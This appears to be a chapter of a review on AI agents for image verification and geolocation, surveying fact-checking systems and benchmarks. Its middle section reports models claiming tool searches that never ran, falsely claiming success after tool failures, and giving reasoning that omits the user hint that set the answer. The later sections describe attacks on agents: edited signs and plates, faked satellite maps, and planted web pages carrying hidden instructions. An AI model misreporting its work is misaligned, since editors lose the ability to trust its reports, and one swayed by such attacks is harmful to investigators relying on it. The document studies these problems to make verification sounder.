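Researchers have built systems that try to distinguish an image's true context from false ones. *MemeTrace* (2026) traces memes by reading any text in the picture, checking a local database, and then running reverse image and web searches. It keeps searching until one of its components judges the evidence sufficient and trustworthy for eleven items in its report.

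In *Fact-Checking at Scale*, Phan, Le-Duc and colleagues (2025) built a system for a competition that used real cases from fact-checkers' archives. Each case included images or video with a title, description and location, and the system had to report the source, place, time and other findings. It placed second among four teams, with 644.65 points to the winner's 844.22.

To date an item, the system runs a text search and a reverse image search on key frames. It ranks the results by how closely their wording matches the supplied title, description and location, and stops at the first confident result with a date. Phan and colleagues chose this rule to save money, since their free search account allowed 100 searches a month. They acknowledge that the rule may miss stronger evidence in later frames. The ranking is also weak when the supplied description is the false caption, because pages that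 repeat the caption will match best. An investigator would keep looking for an earlier copy that contradicted the caption.

On a separate test of 1,000 images, the team's best method was 96.0% accurate at judging whether a caption misrepresented its picture, compared with 86.2% for o4-mini without a search. The method first checks whether any website already says that the picture and caption don't belong together. This is sensible in practice, but some of the method's accuracy may come from finding existing fact checks.

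### COVE and the missing context

*COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) presents a system that works out the true context of a picture before judging its caption. The system gathers the text of pages found by reverse image search, compares the picture with Wikipedia entries for people and places, and writes a description of the picture. A language model uses this material to fill in seven items, any of which it may mark "Unknown": source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. If the date or location is missing, the system searches Wikipedia for clues to it. A model then compares the caption with the completed list.

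The researchers tested COVE on two collections. The first pairs news photos with captions from other news photos, and COVE judged 86.7% of these captions correctly. The second has 624 images from real fact checks, many of them from India and East Africa, each with one false and one accurate caption. On these, COVE's accuracy fell to 58.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It caught 83.3% of the false captions but recognised only 33.0% of the accurate ones.

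When the researchers gave the same model the true context, its accuracy on the real cases rose to 95.9%. This figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, because GPT-4 had written the accurate captions from that context. But the model also caught 92.1% of the false captions, which fact-checkers had found in circulation. The model therefore has more trouble finding the facts than comparing a caption with them.

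An analysis of COVE's mistakes supports this. On the real cases, wrong context caused 57.1% of the errors, missing context caused 36.9%, and faulty reasoning by the model at the last step caused 1.2%. The largest single cause was a match with an irrelevant Wikipedia entry, which was especially common with African and South Asian images. COVE also did worst at identifying the source, the item that matters most for tracing, where it scored 0.6 out of 100 on a measure of how well its wording matched the correct answer.

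Good context also helps people judge captions. Six students judged 90 new captions for pictures that COVE or an older system had already examined. The three students who received COVE's context improved from 34.4% to 85.6% correct. The other three received the older system's explanations of what was wrong with a previous caption, and improved from 38.9% to 60.0%. A record of where and when someone took a picture is more useful for checking a new caption than a verdict on an old one.

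### EviScene and pictures without captions

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a picture without a caption and asked whether the situation it shows has factual support. An agent could take up to 24 actions, such as zooming in, reading text, searching the web, running a reverse image search or comparing the picture with others. The researchers blocked fact-checking websites so that agents could not look up a published verdict. The test set had 377 pictures of true situations and 1,150 of false ones.

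The researchers scored the verdicts and recorded how often an answer had both the right verdict and enough evidence to justify it. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, graded the answers against private reference material.

| Model | True situations accepted | False situations rejected | Right verdict with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, picture only | 79.6% | 72.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 83.8% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
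| Gemini 3.1 Pro, picture only | 28.7% | 96.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 29.7% | 95.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with tools, before training | 51.2% | 93.5% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with tools, after training | 80.1% | 78.0% | 52.3% |

Tools hardly changed how often GPT-5.5 reached the right verdict, but they greatly increased how often it supported that verdict with enough evidence. Even with tools, about a third of its correct verdicts lacked enough evidence. Without image search, the trained Qwen model's average accuracy across true and false pictures fell from 79.1% to 74.5%, and the share of its answers with both the right verdict and enough evidence fell from 52.3% to 40.0%.

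The most striking error was again rejecting true material. Before training, the Qwen agent wrongly rejected nearly half the true situations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about 70% even with tools. Training helped Qwen a great deal, but its remaining false alarms would still burden a newsroom where most pictures are genuine. If 900 of 1,000 incoming pictures showed true situations, the trained model, at its error rates in the test, would wrongly reject about 179 of them and correctly reject 78 of the 100 false ones, so only about 30% of its rejections would be right.

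EviScene also applies a different standard from a court's. Wang and colleagues count an image as supported if the situation it shows is true, regardless of how the image was made. An AI-generated picture of a real event can therefore pass. The fake picture that Full Fact traced after the Minab strike could pass too, if it showed nothing false. To use a photo as evidence, a court has to know that a camera recorded the scene.

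### When the search finds nothing

A reverse image search can miss an image that is on several public websites. In *No Exact Matches Found*, Hunter (2026) searched for a photo taken in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Google Lens returned no exact matches, with a message that the photo might be unique or not yet widely shared. Google's AI Mode confidently gave the wrong location. Yandex, a Russian search engine, found the same file in three sizes on multiple websites. Hunter writes that each result shows only what one engine could retrieve from one index, in one search mode, at that moment.

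The gaps may be worst for the images that human rights investigators need most. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, used Google Lens in a fact-checking system that came third in a competition. Lens often returned nothing for graphic images or for claims from as far back as 2022. When it did return matches, many were Facebook or Instagram pages, which their software could not read, so they had to discard them. An agent with the same limits would miss posts where a video may have first appeared.

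An empty search can still be a useful clue alongside others. *Viral photo of funeral for girls killed in Israeli strike* (2026), a fact-check by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, began with a reverse image search that found no credible outlet using a supposed photo of the Minab funeral. The fact-checker then found visual inconsistencies, including identical photo frames beside two of the bodies. Those flaws were much stronger evidence than the missing match, since a search for an authentic but previously unpublished photo would also have returned nothing.

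*NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) is meant for images that return no web pages, as was the case for 172 of the 624 real images used to test COVE. It compares an image with more than 77,000 articles from *The New York Times*, picks those that seem to concern the same place or event, and passes the three best matches to a language model, which estimates the date and location. On the 172 images, this combination scored more than eight points higher than COVE on a 100-point measure of how close the estimates were to the correct date and location.

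Wrong dates were the most common error. In a sample of 50 *New York Times* photos, the model gave 36 wrong dates and 15 wrong locations. The articles led it to correct its location for five of these photos, but to replace a correct location with a wrong one for six others. On the full test set, the articles helped on balance, raising the share of exactly correct locations from 32.5% to 35.5% and of exactly correct dates from 3.2% to 4.8%.

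## Whether an agent's account of its methods and confidence can be trusted

Investigators document their work so that others can check it, but this helps only if the documentation is true. When a colleague writes that she compared a video with satellite images, an editor can usually assume that she did, even if she may have done it badly. With a language model, the editor also has to question whether the work was done at all. Copilot invented an entire investigation of an earthquake photo, and ChatGPT told The Paper's fact-checkers that it had matched terrain but later said it had not.

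### Three records of one run

An agent's run can leave three records:

- The log of tool calls. The software around the model writes it, and it shows which tools ran, with what inputs, and what they returned.
- The visible reasoning, also called the chain of thought. The model generates this text before its answer. Some services show users only a summary of it.
- The final account. This is the answer the user reads, with its explanation and any statement of confidence.

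The log comes from outside the model, but the model generates the other two, and nothing forces them to match the log or each other.

Suppose an agent tries to work out where a street photo was taken, and its reverse image search times out. The log records the failed call. In its visible reasoning, the agent might mention the failure and settle on Porto because of the tiles on a house. It might then tell the user that an image search and the architecture both point to Porto. The visible reasoning may also omit something that decided the answer, such as a mention of Porto in the user's message.

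### Claims about tools that never ran

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao et al., 2026) asked models to explain where Street View scenes were, without giving them any tools. Models from several companies still cited Google Maps, Street View or Google Earth. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right country when it named a village in Ukraine, but it added, "A search on Google Maps confirms this exact location," although it had not run a search.

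Sometimes an agent reports work it did not do largely because of the software around it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 older models working with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shop tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported tool results although no tool had run. In many of these runs, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in one piece of text, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request. Software that stops the model after each request and inserts the real result would prevent this.

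People who see only the final answer can miss the problem. Three annotators judged a sample of these runs against descriptions of the tasks, and Gurram compared their majority verdict with an automatic check of the logs for 85 of the runs. In eight of those, the majority accepted a plausible result from an agent that had used no tools.

### Reports after a tool fails

An agent may also run a tool that fails. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 requests, each with a record of a failed tool call, such as a missing attachment or a page that would not load. They tested three sets of instructions and had people label all 3,600 responses.

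| Instructions to the model | Falsely claimed success | Invented details | Gave a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5's share of false claims of success fell from 34.0% to 3.0% and then to zero. GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 25.0% to 5.5% and then to 2.0%.

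The wording of the request seems to matter a lot. Under the basic instructions, the three larger models falsely claimed success in 85% of responses when the request forced a choice between answers. False claims were also common when the user asked the model to hide the failure, but almost absent in the other conditions. The requests differed in content as well as wording, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a newsroom that demands one pair of coordinates and doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer forces a similar choice.

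The failures in that test were visible to the model. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, compared failures that a tool reports with failures it doesn't. They mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on 688 requests for a value that only a tool could supply. When the tool returned an error, the model never misreported the result under their standard prompt. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, the model gave a value, or a false reason for not having one, 45.3% of the time. The rate was 18.6% for outdated or unavailable data and 8.1% for an empty result.

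Investigators' tools can easily fail without showing an error. An image search can return an empty page because the service blocked the request, and a map service can return an old satellite image without a warning. An agent that treats the empty page as a real search result will report that no earlier copy of a photo exists. Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate of misreporting from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded.

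Both remedies are easy enough to adopt now, but the requests in both studies were artificial. Zhu and colleagues also included no working tools, so they could not tell whether the stricter format also makes models report failures that did not happen.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model's visible reasoning is faithful if it includes what actually influenced the answer. Researchers can't observe those influences directly, so they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

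In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some newer models are much better. These percentages are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though answers may also omit it because they are shorter. Either way, an editor who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

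In geolocation, the hint is often the user's own idea of where the photo comes from. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, gave models street photos with a true sentence such as "I took this near X", where X was up to 6 km from where the photo was taken. For sites that models mostly failed to identify without help, when X was less than 3 km away, the median answer was exactly as far from the correct location as X was. This is what one would expect if the models repeated the hint.

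Zhang and Wang then made three of the models fill in a checklist of visual evidence before answering, covering infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, writing and terrain. The models complied in at least 99.7% of responses and marked only 7% of the entries "not visible". At the difficult sites, their accuracy stayed at 22.2%, and they repeated the hint exactly as often as before. A reader would have seen visual evidence listed above an answer that may have come from the user's hint.

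Explanations can also be poor when the answer is right. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 explanations from three top GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the models' reasons matched the players'.

| Source of the explanation | Match with expert reasons | Country correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with each other | 56.7 | 90–97% |
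| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Text model told the place but not shown the photo | 18.1 | not applicable |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the country about as reliably as the experts, but its reasons matched theirs less well. In one case it identified a roadside post as a German design when the photo was from Czechia. Qwen's explanations were only slightly better than those of a model that had never seen the picture. The gap partly reflects the method of comparison. Good explanations can differ, as the experts' own score of 56.7 shows, and the experts sometimes used a compass that the models didn't have.

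Talreja and colleagues observed that the models tended to begin with a conclusion and then list features that fitted it. This is a serious weakness in a document meant to support verification, because a reviewer most needs to see the features that didn't fit.

### Measuring calibration

An agent's confidence is useful if it shows which answers need the most checking. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. To measure it, a tester collects many answers with their stated confidence, groups them by confidence, and calculates the share correct in each group. The numbers below are invented.

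| Average stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error, which Wasi and colleagues used in TimeSpot, weights each group's gap by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 15 percentage points. This agent is overconfident, especially when its stated confidence is high. Its confidence still helps to sort the answers, because the share correct falls as confidence falls.

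A well-calibrated agent can still give confidence scores that don't help an editor decide which answers to check first. For example, an agent that stated 62% confidence in each of 100 answers would have no calibration error if 62 were correct. For locations, the tester also has to define how close an answer must be to count as correct, because 80% confidence that a photo was taken within 25 km of a point is a much weaker claim than 80% confidence that it was taken within 100 metres.

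Zhang and Wang came closest to an investigator's situation in their second experiment. They gave five models a photo and a place name and asked whether the photo was taken within 150 metres of that place. The false claims named places up to 6 km from where the photo was taken.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
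| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100% |

Across all five models, 83.8% of false acceptances had a confidence of at least 0.8. The median confidence was 0.85 for false acceptances and 0.95 for correct acceptances, a difference too small to filter out the mistakes. Zhang and Wang identify Opus 5 as the exception. It rarely accepted a false claim with high confidence, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones.

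A confidence threshold that works for one model may therefore fail for another. An older benchmark, *From Pixels to Places* (2025), also found that models differed widely in the confidence they stated when locating photos. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the highest confidence and OpenAI's o3 the lowest.

Developers have tried to improve these numbers. Jiang and colleagues designed GeoPAVE to lower its confidence when clues in the photo conflict. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to give separate confidence scores for what they see and how they reason, because a fluent argument can hide a misread image. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the scores depended little on the reasoning before them. When the researchers varied parts of that reasoning, the distribution of the model's visual confidence scores barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after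 the VL-Calibration training. Such scores may still match average accuracy, but they don't assess the evidence in the particular photo.

### Guessing instead of declining

An agent can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the test has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The questions are about facts and don't involve images, so the test can't show how often a model would guess the location of a photo rather than declining to answer.

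Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. It reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. In October, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it answers about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declines 12. Roughly one in five of the answers it gives is therefore wrong, not 59%. A second model with the same 70 correct answers and a rate of 4% would give about one wrong answer and decline 29 questions, which would make it far safer for a newsroom.

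A low rate can also mean that a model often declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The rate also varies with the effort setting. In the October article, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

Companies use the same term for different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. An investigator who reads "2%" in an announcement should find out the numerator and denominator before relying on it.

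### Asking the same question again

If an agent can't report its own uncertainty, its user could run it several times and see whether the answers agree. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, shows why a single run is a poor basis for trust. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the repeated answers to 22 of those questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, but did not test image verification.

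Many answers were accurate and reliable, but in a handful of cases the models were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Others presented outdated information as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Repeating a question doesn't expose these errors if the model makes them every day.

Models can occasionally get even easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

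Repeating a run and taking the majority answer works well against random errors. If each run were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five runs would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But runs of the same model share its training and usually encounter the same misleading clue, so their errors are not independent. Using different models helps, but they can still make the same mistake. In its earlier trial, Full Fact asked three Gemini models and ChatGPT about a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" march from September 2025 that people were sharing as a march in May 2026. All four accepted the wrong date, and their agreement would have looked like strong confirmation.

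Disagreement between runs is therefore more informative than agreement. It shows that at least one answer is wrong, unless the facts changed or new evidence appeared in the meantime. Investigators who repeat a question also have to keep all the answers, because keeping only the preferred one hides the uncertainty that the repetition revealed.

### What a log can settle

The easiest false claims to catch are those that an agent's log contradicts. If an agent claims to have run a reverse image search and the log contains none, software can detect the false claim without another language model. Gurram's check compared each answer with the logged calls and the values they returned. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with a crude text comparison and 5.6% with this check.

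A genuine tool call can still have the wrong input. In another experiment, Gurram changed one input in the first call to a plausible but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among runs where the altered call completed without an error, it rose by 44.7 percentage points. The log of such a run looks like a success unless someone compares the inputs with the question.

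Automatic warnings cannot replace that reading. Gurram also tested a program that withheld answers from suspicious runs. It reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding many answers, and did no better than withholding the same number at random.

The greatest difficulty for image verification is that the decisive step may not involve a tool. A log can prove that an agent opened a satellite image of the right street at 14:05, but not that the fence in the video matches the one in the image, because the model makes that comparison internally. Gurram could check temperatures, dates and prices against recorded values, but there is no recorded value for "the rooflines match". For the comparison to be checked, the agent has to save both pictures with the supposed matches marked, and a person has to look at them.

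## Experiments with altered images and misleading sources

An agent can run every check it reports and still reach a false conclusion if someone has altered the photo, the map or satellite image the agent compares it with, or the web pages the agent reads.

Text added to a photo can give a false location or contain an instruction not to answer. Changing a sign or number plate replaces a true clue with a false one. Slight changes to many pixels can alter how a model interprets a picture without changing the scene a person sees. A correct match can fail if an altered map doesn't show the building in the video where it actually stands. A planted web page presents a false claim as if it came from an ordinary source, and may also contain instructions visible only to software that reads the page's code.

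Most of the photo studies are about privacy. They test ways to stop strangers from working out where someone lives or travels, so an alteration succeeds if the model names any wrong place or gives up. A forger has a harder task, because the model has to name a particular false place and the photo has to match that place when someone checks. The studies therefore show that altering a photo can cause models to make mistakes, but not how often forged evidence would pass verification.

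### Labels, watermarks, triggers and metadata

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEO-Detective*, built an agent that judges how difficult a photo is to locate, chooses tools such as reverse image search, and tries again if its answer is incomplete. They compared it with the plain model it ran on, using four kinds of change:

- A false label is text naming the wrong place, such as "Beijing, China" on a photo of Paris.
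- The watermark is a visible notice that geolocation of the image is prohibited. It has nothing to do with invisible marks such as SynthID.
- A visual trigger is a small added symbol, such as a landmark icon.
- Altered metadata means false location data in the file, such as random coordinates.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o. The share of wrong countries is 100% minus the other two shares, so it may include a few answers that were vague rather than wrong.

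| Change to the photo | Plain model: right country | Plain model: "unknown" | Plain model: wrong country | Agent: right country | Agent: "unknown" | Agent: wrong country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 54% | 6% | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| Watermark | 26% | 74% | 0% | 38% | 17% | 45% |
| False label | 32% | 25% | 43% | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| Visual trigger | 43% | 9% | 48% | 41% | 16% | 43% |
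| Altered metadata | 41% | 50% | 9% | 46% | 10% | 44% |

The watermark raised the agent's "unknown" rate from 10% to 17%. The plain model's rate rose by 20 percentage points, so the agent may have been somewhat more resistant. Zhang and colleagues write that the agent's rate "falls to 17%", which they take as a sign that the watermark loses its force as the agent keeps reasoning, but the rate is lower only in comparison with the plain model's 74%. With OpenAI's o3, the agent was not more resistant, as the watermark raised the "unknown" rate from 33% to 94% for the plain model and from 21% to 84% for the agent.

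The false label mostly led to wrong answers in place of "unknown". Plain o3 showed the same pattern. Its "unknown" rate fell from 33% to 15% and its country accuracy from 50% to 39%, while its city accuracy stayed at 27%. Most of the errors the label caused were probably on photos that the model couldn't confidently locate without it. With GPT-4o, the label lowered country accuracy by nine points for the agent and eight for the plain model, although Zhang and colleagues say the agent lost less accuracy.

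Altered metadata had little effect, and the researchers conclude that the agent doesn't rely on it. An agent that reads the metadata with a tool, as Geo-Sleuth does, might react differently. Its log would then accurately record what the tool returned, even though the coordinate was false.

All the percentages are whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 photos, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Both models are also old now.

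### When an agent won't give up

The most worrying result in the table for evidence work is for unaltered photos. The agent answered "unknown" 44 percentage points less often than plain GPT-4o but named the right country only two points more often, so nearly all the additional answers were wrong.

The pattern was similar with o3 on the 349 photos that the agent had rated difficult. The agent answered "unknown" less often (22.6%, down from 45.8%) and named the correct country more often (40.1%, up from 35.5%). But it also named the wrong country about twice as often (37.3%, up from 18.7%), so about four in five of the extra answers were wrong.

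The agent's stopping rule may explain this. The agent accepts a result only if it names a country, region and city and has a coherent explanation with supporting evidence. Otherwise it tries another tool, so an answer of "unknown" counts as unfinished work. This makes sense in a privacy study, since someone hunting a person can use extra guesses. But an editor gets a complete and plausible answer instead of a warning that the photo may not contain enough information to locate it. A verification agent needs to be able to finish without an answer, and its developers have to stop treating every "unknown" as a failure.

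### Small edits to signs and number plates

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, made changes that are much harder to notice. They observed that the clue that reveals a photo's location is often a minor detail, such as a small floor sign in Khmer script in a photo from Cambodia. Their system looks for such clues and replaces or erases them with an image-editing model, sometimes adding slight pixel noise. It repeats this until its own model no longer identifies the right place, and it undoes any edit that changes the main subject.

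In one example, the system put a French number plate on a car in an image of Rabat, Morocco, and the model's guess at the location changed to Casablanca. After the system replaced a Moroccan sofa with a European one, the guess changed to Oran, Algeria.

Wu and colleagues tested 11 setups, which comprised five general models, each with two prompting methods, and GeoVista, an agent that can zoom in and search the web. They excluded photos dominated by a world-famous landmark, reasoning that people who take such pictures usually want to show where they are. They compared GeoCloak with two older methods, M-Attack and GeoShield, which add noise without editing objects.

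| Measure | Original | M-Attack | GeoShield | GeoCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city, average of 11 setups | 41.2% | 24.5% | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| Right city, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple prompt | 51.3% | 37.3% | 33.2% | 13.8% |
| Right city, GeoVista agent | 35.2% | 21.4% | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| Naturalness, out of 5 | – | 2.31 | 2.23 | 4.57 |

GeoVista lost more than two thirds of its accuracy even with web search. But it runs on a small model, so an agent built on one of the strongest models might recover more. GeoSeer fell from 30.7% to 5.7% on one of the four photo collections.

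Most of the effect came from editing objects. On the same collection, average city accuracy fell from 24.1% to 5.1% with editing alone, to 15.4% with noise alone, and to 4.0% with both. Compressing the edited photos, which might be expected to remove noise, barely improved accuracy.

Asking several models would not have solved the problem either. On the table's averages, about 4.5 of the 11 setups named the right city for a typical original photo, but only about 1.1 for the edited version. If the others had disagreed with each other, that would have warned an editor, but an edit that points towards a neighbouring country can mislead several models in the same direction.

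Wu and colleagues also warned the models to look for manipulated or conflicting clues and discard them before answering. Across the five general models, this raised city accuracy on edited photos from 11.1% to 15.9%, still far below the 43.4% for originals with the ordinary prompt. A model that sees only the edited photo has no sure way to tell which clue is false. On originals, the warning lowered accuracy slightly, to 41.6%, perhaps because the models discarded genuine clues.

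People might do no better with the picture alone. The two people who rated naturalness compared each edited photo with its original. They weren't asked to find the edits without the original or to work out the location, so their ratings don't show whether an investigator would notice the edits. But investigators rarely rely on one copy. The tests assume that nobody has the unedited photo, and a single earlier copy with the Moroccan plate would expose the change. In the Tigray case, four clips showed the same place, so a forger would have needed to change the same details in all of them.

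### A forest over a missile site

An agent can also reach a wrong conclusion about a genuine photo if the map it uses is false. In August 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex Maps, a Russian map service, had covered a military site with fake trees on its map. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *"Яндекс" домалював ліс замість військового об'єкта Росії* (2026) ("Yandex drew in a forest in place of a Russian military site"), the site is on Kotlin island near St Petersburg and once stored Bastion anti-ship missiles. Someone had copied patches of forest and pasted them over the buildings.

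Marko Eklund, a military expert, pointed out seams and repeated patterns in the image. He said people would miss them at a quick glance but notice them immediately if they knew what to look for.

Comparing providers would have revealed the edit even without those flaws, because the site was still visible on Google, Apple and Microsoft maps. Strick (2026), in *Satellite Imagery, manipulation and account transparency*, compared the Yandex image with Google Earth and with World Imagery Wayback, the software company Esri's archive of past versions of its satellite map. Other providers' images showed buildings and paved areas where Yandex had trees. Strick warns that someone using generative AI could have avoided the repetition, and people looking only at the Yandex image might then have missed the edit.

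Yandex had previously relied mainly on blurring. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, describes an investigation by Nordic broadcasters and the Estonian outlet Delfi that found nearly 120 blurred sites near Russia's western border, including military bases and three nuclear power plants. Demokraatti notes that a blur can attract attention to the place it is meant to hide. Copied trees are worse for an agent because they look like ordinary data. If an agent compared a video of the Kotlin site with the Yandex image, the two would clearly contradict each other. GeoPAVE, for example, drops a candidate location after a severe contradiction, so a single false map could make such a system reject the right place, even though its log would show that it had carried out the check properly.

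Comparing two imagery providers may not be enough to reveal what is at a site. In Strick's comparison of a military area in Yongsan, Seoul, the South Korean service Naver Maps shows copied forest, Google Earth shows a blur, and only Esri's archive shows buildings and roads. Purchased imagery can also be altered. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial image he had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area.

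Investigators also have to check that the providers use different images, since two services can license the same one, and that the images were taken at about the same time. If one shows a forest and the other a building, someone may simply have built there in between.

Altered satellite images can also accompany true claims. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times* published before-and-after pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar. According to Strick, DW traced the location to a US naval base in Bahrain and found that the "before" picture was genuine and the "after" picture was AI-generated. Other satellite images showed damage at the base after an Iranian attack. An agent that checked only whether the base had been hit could have answered correctly while citing a fabricated picture as evidence.

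Researchers don't seem to have tested whether agents notice altered maps. The cases above come from people who were already suspicious or who routinely compared sources.

### Planted pages and hidden instructions

Tests of planted web pages are more systematic, though they don't involve images. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top ten search results with fabricated ones that promoted a chosen brand, then counted how often the models recommended it.

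| What the fabricated results contained | Model made the false recommendation |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions addressed to the model | 0.3% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

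Hidden instructions succeeded in only 2 of 572 cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse instructions found in web pages, whereas false evidence contains no instructions for them to refuse. Their result covers only recommendations, so it doesn't show whether hidden text could make an agent skip a search or reveal an investigator's notes.

The choice of model mattered more than the subject of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made the false recommendation, while Gemini 3 Flash made it in 31.4% of cases. Claude often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other results. But in a separate test with no planted pages, it wrongly rejected a genuine agent program, OpenClaw, or add-ons for it, in 8 of 10 cases. Chatbots that call real photos fake show the same trade-off between catching false material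 and accepting genuine material.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of fabricated pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The false recommendation appeared in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two apparently independent pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same false authority made almost no difference. The model seemed to treat pages that looked different as independent confirmation. An editor could make the same mistake with the three agency credits on *Der Spiegel*'s manipulated pictures.

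Telling the models to examine sources and cross-check claims helped only partly. It lowered the rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

A single false article in the search results can make a model much less accurate. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested six models in four fictional worlds with 15,476 news articles and other pages, so that the models could not answer from memory. With one detailed false article at the top of the results for the first search, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The true articles were still available and the models could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, but GPT-5's average number of calls hardly changed, from 6.45 to 6.61, and its stated confidence stayed high. The models are all from 2024 and 2025 and had only a simple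 prompt, so newer agents with stricter instructions may do better.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too much on whatever comes first, but they tested the false article only in the top position. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a study of agents that write long research reports, found that search rank had little influence. The false article's content may therefore have mattered more than its position, since Shah and Ozgur wrote it for the question and included precise invented figures and quotes.

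The two other studies disagree about whether more misleading documents lead to more false conclusions. Chen and colleagues measured an increase in one model, which may not hold for others. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* found no consistent increase. It also found that models labeled the material misleading when asked to check it, but agents could still adopt its conclusions while writing a report. This is a good reason to check each claim in a separate step after the agent has finished.

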